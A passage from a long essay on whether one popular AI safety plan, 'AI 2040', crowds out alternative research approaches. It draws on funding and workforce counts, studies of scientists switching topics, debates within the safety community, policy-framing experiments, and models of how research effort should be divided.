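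It is harder to tell whether popular plans attract new donors. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Since then the German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years, but his foundation had supported such work since 2023. Manifund does not link his decision, or any other large increase, to a particular plan.

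Growth has not ended competition for small grants either. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, split $1 million among 33 of 581 applications. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make between 100 and 200 grants a year to individuals and new projects, but its public database shows only 20 for 2025, and the fund closed in August 2026. BlueDot Impact has since made well over a thousand small grants, so there are probably more chances to get one overall, but a different group of people now decides who does.

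The bulletin sorts money by funder, not by approach, so it can't show whether verification work gained funding that theory lost. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. If Anthropic has drawn resources away from everyone else, much of the evidence would be in its payroll, which is private.

### Where the researchers work

The September 2025 count estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100.

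The count and the claim about Anthropic seem to conflict, but they may not cover the same people. The count puts 40 of 620 technical safety staff at Anthropic. For those 40 to make up most of the field's talent, each would have to be worth more than 14 average researchers elsewhere. The count probably misses many of Anthropic's safety staff, because the numbers for large companies were inferred from their published research. *Have we already lost?* may also be counting people who came from the safety community and now do other work at Anthropic. The count is also seven months older than the claim.

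The count also leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who don't describe their work as AI safety. It lists 10 staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, while someone who works there put the figure at about 18. It includes staff at some broad policy institutes who mostly study other things. These errors are large enough to hide a shift of fifty people from one approach to another.

The breakdown by research area is therefore only a rough guide, especially because it assigns each organisation to a single area. About 120 people worked at organisations classed under interpretability, a third of them at Anthropic, and another 100 worked at the three evaluation groups. Agent foundations, theoretical research into what goals and agency are, had eight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had ended its ten-person technical programme in that area in 2024 and turned to advocacy. This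 took support away from theory without adding any to the 2024 plan.

Many of the organisations outside Anthropic also work on the plan's priorities. METR and Apollo Research do evaluations, and Redwood Research, which specialises in AI control, received more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years. These groups weaken the claim that the community does not exist apart from one company, but they are weaker evidence on whether it still supports a wide range of approaches. Similarly, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) shows that an independent group can raise large sums from several funders, including Coefficient, but not what happened to groups whose ideas those funders disliked.

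Moving researchers into companies can also change what they study. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It put 39% under better use of human feedback in training and 24% under interpretability. It found no papers on controlling models that might be misaligned, and none on multi-agent safety, the study of risks that arise when AI systems interact.

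Delaney and colleagues attributed part of the pattern to incentives. Human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful as well as safer, so a company would pay for some of the research on it anyway. They expected multi-agent safety and two other areas to progress slowly without outside money, and suggested that outside funders fund different research from the companies. Their sample excludes unpublished work and is now more than two years old.

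Some money has since reached these gaps. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and several other funders offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history of the field's research directions, found that directions rarely disappear completely. More often they are absorbed by another direction or become less prominent. The history draws on recorded events and does not measure how much work people did, so a direction might count as surviving with only a handful of researchers.

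### What it costs to change direction

Research on other sciences suggests that getting researchers to switch topics is expensive, so a community that had backed the wrong plan might struggle to move them once it noticed. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated the price by examining which scientists applied when the US National Institutes of Health set aside money, typically $2–3 million, for work on a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. The data covered about 140,000 potential applicants and more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a funding competition.

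Myers used a text-matching program to measure how close each topic was to a scientist's earlier publications. Scientists applied more often when the topic was familiar and when more money was available. Comparing the two effects shows how much extra money offsets a given amount of unfamiliarity.

Familiarity mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to move one standard deviation further from their past work. According to an early abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), that meant an extra $1 million a year.

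One standard deviation is a small change of topic. In Myers's example, a scientist has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and three possible next projects, spread over two standard deviations, all still deal with viruses. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a plain-language summary, Myers (2019) estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, more than any of the institutes' common grants provides.

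Myers also checked whether the targeted grants changed what the winners did, by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and the winners' papers were closer to the target topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. However, Myers found that the grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

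Researchers who do move tend to produce less influential work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, analysed millions of papers and patents. To measure how far an author had moved with each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those the author had cited before. Of the papers closest to their author's past work, 7.4% ranked in the top 5% for citations in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest away.

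Hill and colleagues found this penalty across fields and career stages, and among researchers who turned to studying COVID-19. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, since a newcomer's good idea may go unread because nobody in the field knows them. But an AI safety researcher who switches approaches would face that problem too.

The penalty for changing disciplines starts before researchers have much expertise or reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that doctoral programmes are less likely to admit applicants from other disciplines. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage. Applicants from other disciplines who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research.

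The pandemic also shows what can happen when much of science turns to one problem. According to *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, researchers developed vaccines in record time, while other work suffered. Top clinical journals published fewer articles on other subjects as they published more on COVID-19. Drug companies and hospitals had suspended about 1,200 clinical trials by July 2020. The drop in articles looks like crowding out, since leading journals have limited space. The suspended trials are weaker evidence of crowding out, because many researchers had lost access to hospitals.

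Switching is probably cheaper in AI safety than in biomedicine, where one piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Many people also joined the field because they worry about AI, and they might change topic without being paid to if someone persuaded them that another approach was more useful. BlueDot Impact's career transition grants generally range from $20,000 to $200,000, but they go to people who already want to move, whereas Myers estimated how much money it takes to move people who would rather stay on their current topic.

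Changing subjects is hard for researchers, which protects other approaches at first. An experienced theorist is unlikely to become a treaty negotiator just because AI 2040 was popular, so a newly favoured plan will mostly attract newcomers and people who already do similar work. The same difficulty later makes the shift hard to undo. Myers's scientists seem to have drifted back towards their old subjects when the grants ran out, but a researcher whose first job was on the favoured plan has no old subject to return to. As more of the field's senior people work on that plan, fewer are left to teach newcomers anything else or to recommend them for other jobs.

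## How a favoured plan absorbs attention and criticism

A plan can draw attention away from other approaches before it attracts any money. A detailed plan is easier to discuss than a vague one, so people start comparing other proposals with it. Most of these people never read the plan and argue about a few phrases instead. If supporting it becomes a sign of belonging to a group, its critics may lose friends or harm their careers. Rival plans suffer because fewer people read them, and so does the favoured plan, because its supporters stop hearing what is wrong with it.

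### The plan everyone compares with

The reception of AI 2040 shows how quickly a detailed plan can become the standard for comparison. Mowshowitz grouped objections to it under ten headings, including that America would never agree and that the economic forecasts were too optimistic, but found that a large share of the responses he received fitted none of them. He advised people who think either country would refuse the plan to start working out an alternative. Steven Adler, another commentator, called the plan far from perfect but wanted its critics to set out a stronger competing vision.

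Comparing every proposal with one plan forces critics to be specific, but it favours alternatives that resemble that plan. To compete with AI 2040, a plan needs dates, an account of the economy and a way to verify a treaty. A programme of theoretical research might be just as valuable without describing what will happen in 2035.

Comparing other approaches with a favoured plan can also bring in the plan's assumptions. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum who later criticised Alexander's defence of lead plans, wants faster work on defences such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics. He favours them because he doesn't know whether superintelligence will arrive soon, and they would help either way. Mowshowitz agrees that these defences are worth building, but thinks they would not be enough in a world with superintelligence. He may be right, but his objection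 depends on superintelligence arriving soon, which Buterin is unsure about. People who judge Buterin's approach only by how well it would work in AI 2040's future miss much of its appeal.

Some of the attention AI 2040 received probably didn't come at the expense of other safety plans. Several of its critics think superintelligence is distant or a fantasy, and would have had little reason to read a different plan that July. The loss to other plans is clearer when specialists are involved. The researcher Richard Ngo helped to critique and improve AI 2040 while it was being written, then published a separate critique of the result. Few people can do that kind of work, and other plans need it too.

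### What survives the summary

Mowshowitz expected most people who discussed AI 2040 not to read it, and to talk mainly about five points: slowing down AI, making a deal with China, monitoring the world's main sources of computing power, letting each side destroy the other's computing power, and superintelligence still arriving by 2040 after enormous economic growth. That list omits two of Kokotajlo's four principles, publishing the research and spreading the technology.

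Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagreed with parts of AI 2040 but praised its push to share information and distribute AI widely, the two principles he liked most. Someone who heard only that the plan would slow down AI would not learn that a researcher at a leading company shared these principles.

The short version also caused arguments about what the plan was. Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic, described it as pausing to work out what to do. Larsen, who co-wrote it, replied that the pause comes only when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and asked whether Tabarrok had read the plan. Tabarrok pointed out that its main recommendation was to buy time. Ngo had suggested removing the dates so that readers would not fixate on 2040, but Mowshowitz thought critics would then have complained about the lack of dates.

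A slogan can blur the differences between a plan and its closest rivals. A complete shutdown, a cap on AI chips and a domestic law that slows American companies can all be summarised as "slow down AI". The shared slogan may help these proposals if AI 2040 makes slowing down respectable. But a reader who rejects AI 2040 because they think China would never accept inspections might also dismiss the domestic law, which doesn't need China's consent. The slogan also leaves out approaches unrelated to a slowdown, such as interpretability.

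### When a plan becomes a side

In October 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sorted the community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* People in one camp think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first, safely, while people in the other oppose the race. The camps correspond roughly to supporters of lead plans and pause plans.

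Tegmark based the division partly on who had signed two public statements. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. A 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and there was broad agreement that it would be safe. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did. He thought that most people, including senior decision-makers, saw only a choice between being for or against AI, and that they should know about this division.

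Some people who replied agreed that the disagreement was real but worried that asking which side people were on would harden it. One argued that advocates of caution have the stronger arguments but are a minority, so they would do better in a discussion than in a fight. He or she cited climate change in the United States, where more people came to doubt that humans were causing it even as the evidence grew. Another reader thought the comparison relied too heavily on American politics. Defenders of Tegmark's post answered that the 2023 statement had united people who wanted incompatible things, and that being polite about this would not make the race safer.

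Many people also fit neither camp. One participant wanted strong global coordination and safety work in case coordination failed, and thought that a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop on its own. Another, a member of the campaign group PauseAI, pointed out that someone at Anthropic could reasonably sign the 2025 statement without joining either side.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, describes the same disagreement as a division of labour. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. People working on one plan can be glad that others are working on the other, in case their own fails. The post claims, without giving funding figures, that Plan 2 receives far more money, so even people who have more faith in Plan 2 might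 do more good by supporting Plan 1.

The writer thinks people are reluctant to support Plan 1 in public partly for social reasons. Some people work on Plan 2 because they sincerely want to help, and others because they want status and have found reasons to justify the work. Both groups work in the same places, and the sincere people pick up the others' reluctance. The writer feared that Tegmark's question would push the two groups closer together. Some readers thought the writer was too quick to see bad motives. One had met people who understood the arguments that alignment is very hard but found them unconvincing.

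People may stay silent because they expect to be punished for taking a side, even if nobody would punish them. Tegmark reports that someone at a top AI company would have signed the 2025 statement but feared the professional consequences. He offered to collect conditional signatures, which would let employees promise to sign if five or ten colleagues did too. An OpenAI employee who opposed the statement replied that nobody there would suffer for signing it, and that he knew of no pushback against colleagues who had supported a Californian AI safety bill. Others answered that he could not speak for future managers or employers.

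Ties of friendship and employment could protect a company from criticism in the same way. In early 2025 a campaigner for a pause claimed that so many effective altruists worked at Anthropic that the movement no longer scrutinised the company properly. The campaigner also thought that loyalty to Anthropic made it hard for effective altruists to support PauseAI. Other people in the discussion pointed to a critical post about the company and to existing criticism of its safety policy. The campaigner considered the post far too mild.

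Anthropic has harsh critics within the community, but nobody knows how much more criticism there would be without these ties. In the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, one participant blamed Anthropic's chief executive for much of the race that the company uses to justify its work. People who have stayed silent do not appear in such discussions. An anonymous survey could ask researchers whether they had withheld a criticism, whom it concerned and what they feared would happen. The answers would help to distinguish people who are afraid to criticise Anthropic from those who approve of it.

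### Experiments on competing proposals

Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether hearing about one proposal makes people less supportive of another. In 2019 three behavioural scientists published six experiments on two climate policies. The milder one was a nudge in which energy companies would put households on a renewable plan unless they opted out. The stronger one was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

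Participants imagined they were policymakers. In the basic experiment, some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax fell when the nudge was available, even though participants could choose both. The policy graduates in the last row of the table considered the two policies one after the other, in varying order.

| Participants | Type of nudge | Support for tax, alone or first | Support for tax, with or after the nudge |
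|---|---|---|---|
| 201 Americans | Green energy | 70% | 55% |
| 402 Americans who read more about the tax's costs | Green energy | 45% | 26% |
| 400 Americans who read the same description | Retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
| 321 public policy graduates | Green energy | 76% | 59% |

A nudge about retirement savings had no effect on support for the carbon tax, which suggests that people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies at once. They seem to have treated the green energy nudge as a less painful way to deal with the same problem. The green energy nudge had a smaller effect in some experiments, where it could have been chance, but the effect was clear when the researchers pooled the climate results. It also appeared among the graduates who had worked on public policy.

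Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed at about 86% among the general public. The loss of support for the tax could also be reversed. In the last experiment, 60% of people supported the tax after considering the nudge, but 72% did if they had also read that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions. Support for the nudge hardly changed.

In AI safety, a verified international slowdown resembles the tax because it requires a lot of everybody, while voluntary commitments by companies resemble the nudge. If people respond in the same way, voluntary commitments could weaken support for AI 2040, but AI 2040 is unlikely to weaken support for them. A lead plan might also weaken support for AI 2040 if people hear that careful companies can keep everyone safe without a treaty. Pause campaigners could reduce the effect by explaining how little the easier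 measures would achieve alone.

The second set of experiments concerned a common complaint about AI safety, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this complaint into a series of causal claims and questions each one. For example, some critics say that talk of extinction generates hype and investment, but ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the fear.

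*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the complaint on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. All groups then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

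Reading about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the first study, it made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third study, which was larger. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones throughout.

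The third and largest body of research concerns solar geoengineering, cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Opponents fear that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions. SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement* (2024), a short review of the evidence, reports that studies of the public generally find no such effect, and that some find the opposite. In one exception, support for cutting emissions fell among participants who read that geoengineering was a "great solution" that left little more to do, but not among those who read a neutral description.

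Studies of behaviour have had similar results. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) ran an experiment with real money on a representative sample of 2,284 Americans and found no significant effect on their choices or stated views. A Facebook experiment on about 340,000 people found little effect in either direction, except when the messages or the people delivering them were extreme.

In another experiment, on 2,509 Americans in April 2024, some participants read a balanced account of geoengineering that included its risks. Their support for eight climate policies did not change significantly, but they became more worried about global warming and less confident that technology would solve the problem without cuts to emissions. Learning that scientists were considering such a drastic step may have made the problem seem more serious, which could explain why the feared effect is hard to find.

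### Substitutes, complements and specialists

These results are consistent with each other if the effect depends on whether people see one proposal as an easy substitute for the other. The green energy nudge seemed to offer progress on climate change without the cost of a tax. Geoengineering had a similar effect only when the description made it sound like a complete solution. A balanced description presented it as risky and incomplete, so people still had good reason to cut emissions. Worrying about extinction is no substitute for dealing with biased software, so the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study had no reason to stop caring about bias.

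An approach to AI safety can weaken or strengthen support for other approaches, depending on how its supporters describe it. For example, people may stop supporting a treaty if a company says its alignment research makes one unnecessary, but they have a reason to want one if the company says the research needs ten more years.

It is much less clear how these results apply to people who work on AI safety. A headline or a paragraph can introduce a member of the public to a new idea, but specialists already know the main plans, and many have a job or a reputation that depends on one of them. The 2019 experiments help somewhat, since the nudge also affected people with policy experience, but those people were making hypothetical decisions with no consequences for them.

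Specialists also face different limits on their choices. A survey participant can worry about two dangers at once or vote for two policies, but a funder cannot spend the same money twice. Hoes and Gilardi's findings could therefore be right about public concern even if a funder moved all its money from one danger to the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

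Surveying the people inside an institution may not solve the problem. *Navigating the 'moral hazard' argument in synthetic biology's application* points out that institutions have their own incentives, which can lead them to act differently from what their members say in surveys. Members may also have reasons to hide their intentions.

Specialists on geoengineering disagree about its effects far more than the public studies suggest. For its *Emissions survey* in November 2025, SRM360 informally asked 29 people in the field how much geoengineering would speed up or delay emissions cuts, and their answers varied widely. SAPEA's *Solar radiation modification* (2024), an evidence review for the European Commission, warns that some groups may use the technology to argue for weaker or later cuts. One of the most controversial questions among SAPEA's experts was whether research on the technology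 would delay cuts. Some of these experts do research that others think should be banned, so their answers also bear on whether a colleague's work is legitimate. Pause campaigners and safety researchers at AI companies are in much the same position.

Records of what institutions did are therefore more useful than surveys, though they have problems too. Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker (2021) give a British example in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. In 2009, the Royal Society recommended £100 million of geoengineering research. The government funded three projects, which ended in 2014, and the country's emissions fell by more than 30% in the years after the recommendation. Bodansky and Parker acknowledge that nobody knows whether emissions would have fallen further if ministers had never heard of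 geoengineering.

### Replies to AI 2040 and work on alternatives

The best evidence that AI 2040 helped other approaches is that the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, called for rival scenarios. In that call, the group linked to six existing proposals, including the White House's AI Action Plan and papers from OpenAI and from Anthropic's chief executive, and argued that their lack of detail could hide contradictions.

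The group also wanted versions of Plan A with important parts changed, and plans that it considered worse but easier to carry out. The last request is especially useful to people who think Plan A is politically impossible. However, the group asked anyone making a serious attempt to get in touch, and it expected to do some of the work itself. Rival plans written with the group's help might share its assumptions about how AI will develop.

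The plan quickly drew detailed counter-arguments. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought warned that computing power would build up as "dry tinder" during the slowdown. The AI Futures Project suggested a version of the plan that would limit computing power itself. Ngo's critique, *Selective Optimism*, argued that readers couldn't easily tell which parts of the story were goals and which were there for realism. He also disliked the framing of a race with China. The AI Futures Project read his critique as close to a plan that starts with domestic regulation.

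Most of this work is still about Plan A. Davidson's warning improves it, but would be of little use to someone designing a plan without a treaty. Ngo's critique contains the beginnings of an alternative that somebody would still have to develop. Bleys Goodson made the clearest attempt at a separate plan among the reactions Mowshowitz collected. He was looking for a less authoritarian route to safe, open research, and offered a tool for modelling the future but did not yet have a plan. Buterin's defensive programme is a real alternative, but he was promoting it before AI 2040 came out, so Plan A did not prompt it.

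How people classify this work can considerably change the estimate of crowding out. Suppose that without AI 2040, specialists would have spent 1,000 hours on other plans. After its release, they spend 300 hours on other plans and 1,200 on replies to AI 2040. Other plans have lost 700 hours and AI 2040 has gained 1,200, so the displacement ratio is about 0.58. But if specialists spent 400 of the reply hours turning Ngo's suggestion into a full domestic-first plan, those hours belong with the other plans. The loss is then 300 hours, the gain is 800, and the ratio falls to about 0.38.

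One test is whether a piece of work would still be useful if AI 2040's main assumptions were wrong. A better way to inspect Chinese data centres would not help much if China refused any deal, but a design for an American regulator might still help, even though its author wrote it in response to Plan A.

Criticism of a popular idea can also free attention for other ideas, even if the criticism doesn't offer an alternative. Bodansky and Parker describe this happening with a proposal to fertilise the ocean with iron so that algae would absorb carbon dioxide. Opponents feared that field experiments would make governments too enthusiastic about the proposal. Instead, more than a dozen experiments raised doubts about whether it worked and what side effects it had, and policymakers and research funders turned to other ways of removing carbon. Those alternatives already existed, and the funders were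 willing to change their minds.

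## How early agreement can hide a better approach

Scientists learned that ocean fertilisation had problems because they kept testing it. When everyone abandons an approach, nobody produces the results that would show it was better than it looked. A community that always follows its current favourite will therefore find out if it overrated that favourite, but may never find out that it underrated an alternative.

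### A good approach with a bad start

Suppose researchers can choose between approaches X and Y. X succeeds in 50% of attempts and Y in 60%, but nobody knows this. They try each one ten times, and by chance X succeeds six times and Y only four.

The researchers start by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). They then estimate each approach's success rate as its successes plus one, divided by its trials plus two. X has the higher estimate, so everyone moves to it.

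| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Successes in the first ten trials | 6 | 4 |
| Estimate after those trials | 7/12, or 0.58 | 5/12, or 0.42 |
| Estimate after 1,000 more trials of X | about 0.50 | 5/12, or 0.42 |

X turns out to be worse than it seemed, and its estimated success rate falls towards 0.5. That is still above the estimate of 5/12 for Y, so nobody goes back to Y. The researchers now know almost exactly how good X is, but as long as they stay with it, they get about one fewer success in every ten attempts than they would with Y.

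This kind of bad luck is fairly common, since Y would succeed four times or fewer in about one in six sets of ten trials. People could return to Y if X had a bad run. If X's next five attempts all failed, its estimate would drop to 7/17, just below Y's. But the chance of that is 1 in 32, and a short bad run hardly changes X's estimate once X has a long record.

Correcting the mistake would require little sacrifice. Ten more trials of Y, with average luck, would produce six successes and raise its estimate to 11/22, level with X. Based on the estimates they had, the researchers would expect to give up less than one success by trying Y instead of X in those ten trials. But anyone who cares only about their next attempt will choose X and leave others to test Y.

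Research on stomach ulcers followed a similar course. Doctors had long suspected both excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial theory for over two decades. Antacids relieved the symptoms, so work on acid kept producing moderate successes, as X does in the example. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually showed that bacteria cause most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005.

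The 2024 plan assumed that nobody could soon halt AI development. This assumption was hard to correct because the people who accepted it were unlikely to fund the campaigns that might have tested it.

### Backing the less likely theory

The philosopher Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a community can do better when some of its members pursue a theory that everyone considers less likely. He imagined chemists seeking the structure of a molecule. They can study X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and each chemist has a better chance with X-rays. If they all choose X-rays but only guesswork can solve the problem, they never solve it.

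Suppose n of N chemists use X-rays and the rest use guesswork. Kitcher gives the X-ray method a chance of success of p₁(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly extra chemists help. This chance rises quickly with the first few chemists and then levels off at p₁, the method's chance with unlimited staff. Guesswork follows the same formula, with p₂ and N − n in place of p₁ and n. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two.

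That sum is highest when moving one more chemist in either direction makes no difference, which happens when p₁e^(−kn) equals p₂e^(−k(N−n)). Solving for n gives the best number of chemists to put on X-rays:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

Suppose 100 chemists can each use X-rays or guesswork on the same problem. With enough people, X-rays would have a 60% chance of success (p₁ = 0.6) and guesswork a 30% chance (p₂ = 0.3). Let k, the rate at which each method approaches its limit as people join, be 0.1. The community does best with about 53 chemists using X-rays and 47 using guesswork, which gives it an 89% chance of success, compared with 60% if all 100 use X-rays. The split is nearly even, although X-rays are twice as promising, because the last few dozen people on either method add almost nothing. In general, some chemists should use guesswork whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, where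 N is the number of chemists.

The best split also depends little on the odds. If X-rays were ten times as promising as guesswork, 38 of the 100 chemists should still use guesswork. This matters when nobody can agree on p₁ and p₂. The split depends more on whether extra people still help. If k were only 0.005, even 100 people would achieve less than 40% of a method's potential, and all of them should use X-rays.

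Kitcher also considers the case of two methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. If each needs less than half of the workforce to reach its full potential, the community should pursue both. If each needs everybody, the community should choose the more promising one. A treaty that requires broad political support may need a critical mass, whereas ten people can usefully study the inside of an AI model on their own.

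The chemists still need a reason to choose guesswork. Kitcher suggests that selfish chemists might choose it more readily than high-minded ones. If the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being the discoverer, a method becomes less attractive as more people use it. In the example, about 68 chemists would choose X-rays and 32 guesswork, which leaves the community's chance of success within one percentage point of the best possible. The incentive fails when guesswork needs a critical mass of chemists, because one who switches alone achieves nothing. Several have to switch together, as when the head of a laboratory takes the students along.

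Kitcher assumes his chemists know how likely each method is to succeed with any given number of people working on it, which he admits is an idealisation. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon object that his results are fragile, because slightly weakening two key assumptions makes the scientists behave quite differently, according to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg's summary of their work. The objection applies more to the exact split than to the underlying point that a person can believe one theory is more likely and still work on another because enough people are working on the first. A community could therefore agree on which plan is best without everyone working on it.

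### Sharing every result

In the example of X and Y, everyone saw every result. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses computer simulations to examine what happens when people see only some of them. Simulated researchers choose between an established method that works half the time and a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random opinion of the new method. In every round, they run 1,000 trials of whichever method they think is better, then revise their opinions using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

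The new method is in fact slightly better, with a success rate of 0.501. But the group learns about it only while someone is using it, so if everyone gives it up, the learning stops. Zollman compared several networks of three to ten researchers. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the group agreed sooner but was more often wrong, because an unlucky batch of results reached everybody at once and could put the whole group off the new method. When each researcher saw only the results of two neighbours in a ring, someone usually kept using the new method long enough to show that it was better.

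In a 2010 version of the model, stubbornness gave similar protection, because researchers who began with strong opinions did not abandon them after a few bad results. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected could keep disagreeing for too long. Disagreement helps when it is temporary. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of improving a group's solutions work by keeping several solutions under consideration for a while. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* adds that the same mechanisms can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

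The benefit of seeing fewer results is limited. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings, running each at least 10,000 times. With ten researchers, raising the new method's success rate from 0.501 to 0.51 cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and at 0.525 the advantage disappeared. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 0.501, rings were right 100% of the time and fully connected groups 99.12%, but the rings took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the connected groups.

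Restricting communication therefore helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the methods were hard to tell apart. In a related model whose researchers often tried the method that looked worse, connected groups did better than rings. Rosenstock and colleagues think it is better to let researchers share all their results, and either have some of them keep exploring the less popular theory or have the group demand more data before accepting or rejecting one. In every model they discussed, the group needed a temporary diversity of approaches.

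It is unclear whether AI safety meets the conditions in which restricting communication helps. With hundreds of technical researchers, the field looks like one of the large groups that usually find the right answer. But if they mostly read the same few experiments, they have much less independent evidence than the same number of simulated researchers would. Fewer people than that also decide which approaches are tried, since so much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving.

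### Copying choices without seeing the evidence

People often know what others have chosen but not what evidence they had. This can lead to an information cascade, in which people ignore their own evidence and copy the people before them. Suppose funders decide one after another whether to back plan X or plan Y. Y is better, and each funder's private research points to the right plan 70% of the time. The first two get misleading results and back X. The third funder's research points to Y, but the two earlier choices seem to outweigh it, so this funder also backs X, as does every later funder for the same reason.

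A hundred funders could then back X, even though only the first two choices reveal any private research. If funders follow their own research whenever the evidence is tied, they end up in the wrong cascade about 16% of the time. If they instead decided independently and counted their votes, the majority would almost always be right.

Cascades are less likely when people publish their reasons, as many in AI safety do. A reader who disagrees with AI 2040 can check its supplements instead of counting its supporters. Grants and job moves are less informative, because observers may not know whether they came from careful research or from trust in an earlier funder. A single good public study can end a cascade once people realise how little evidence was behind it.

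### When a leading scientist dies

The best evidence on whether established leaders keep alternatives out is *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), which examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. The study used a program that matches papers by content to define 3,076 narrow subfields around these scientists' recent work. It compared them with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. Before the deaths, publication in the two sets of subfields followed similar trends.

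After a star's death, the star's coauthors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and everyone else published 8.6% more, not counting the star's own papers. Because coauthors had produced only about 11% of the papers, total output rose by roughly 5%, though that increase could have been chance. National Institutes of Health grants shifted in the same direction.

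The increase was largest among influential papers. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers among the most cited 1% of their year, but no more in the least cited quarter. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. They studied the subfield's central topics but drew on newer research and work from other fields.

The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 served on the institutes' funding panels, and another three edited journals. The increase was larger when the scientist who died was more eminent, which suggests that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. It tended to be smaller where the star's collaborators held influential positions or where researchers mostly worked with one another, but some of those differences were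 small enough to be due to chance.

These results fit the idea that a dominant view can discourage good work by others. They do not show that the stars were wrong, since the newcomers' papers rarely overturned what the subfield believed. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to sciences with a different structure. AI safety is much smaller than the life sciences, and outsiders seem less hesitant there, since AI 2040 drew public criticism within days. Still, writing a critical post takes less commitment than spending years on a rival approach, which is closer to what the study measured.

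### Measures of narrowing in AI research

AI research as a whole offers a longer record of a field gathering around one approach. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022, first released in 2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos examined the rise of deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons on data. They sorted the abstracts of AI preprints up to August 2020 into topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how much the topics differed.

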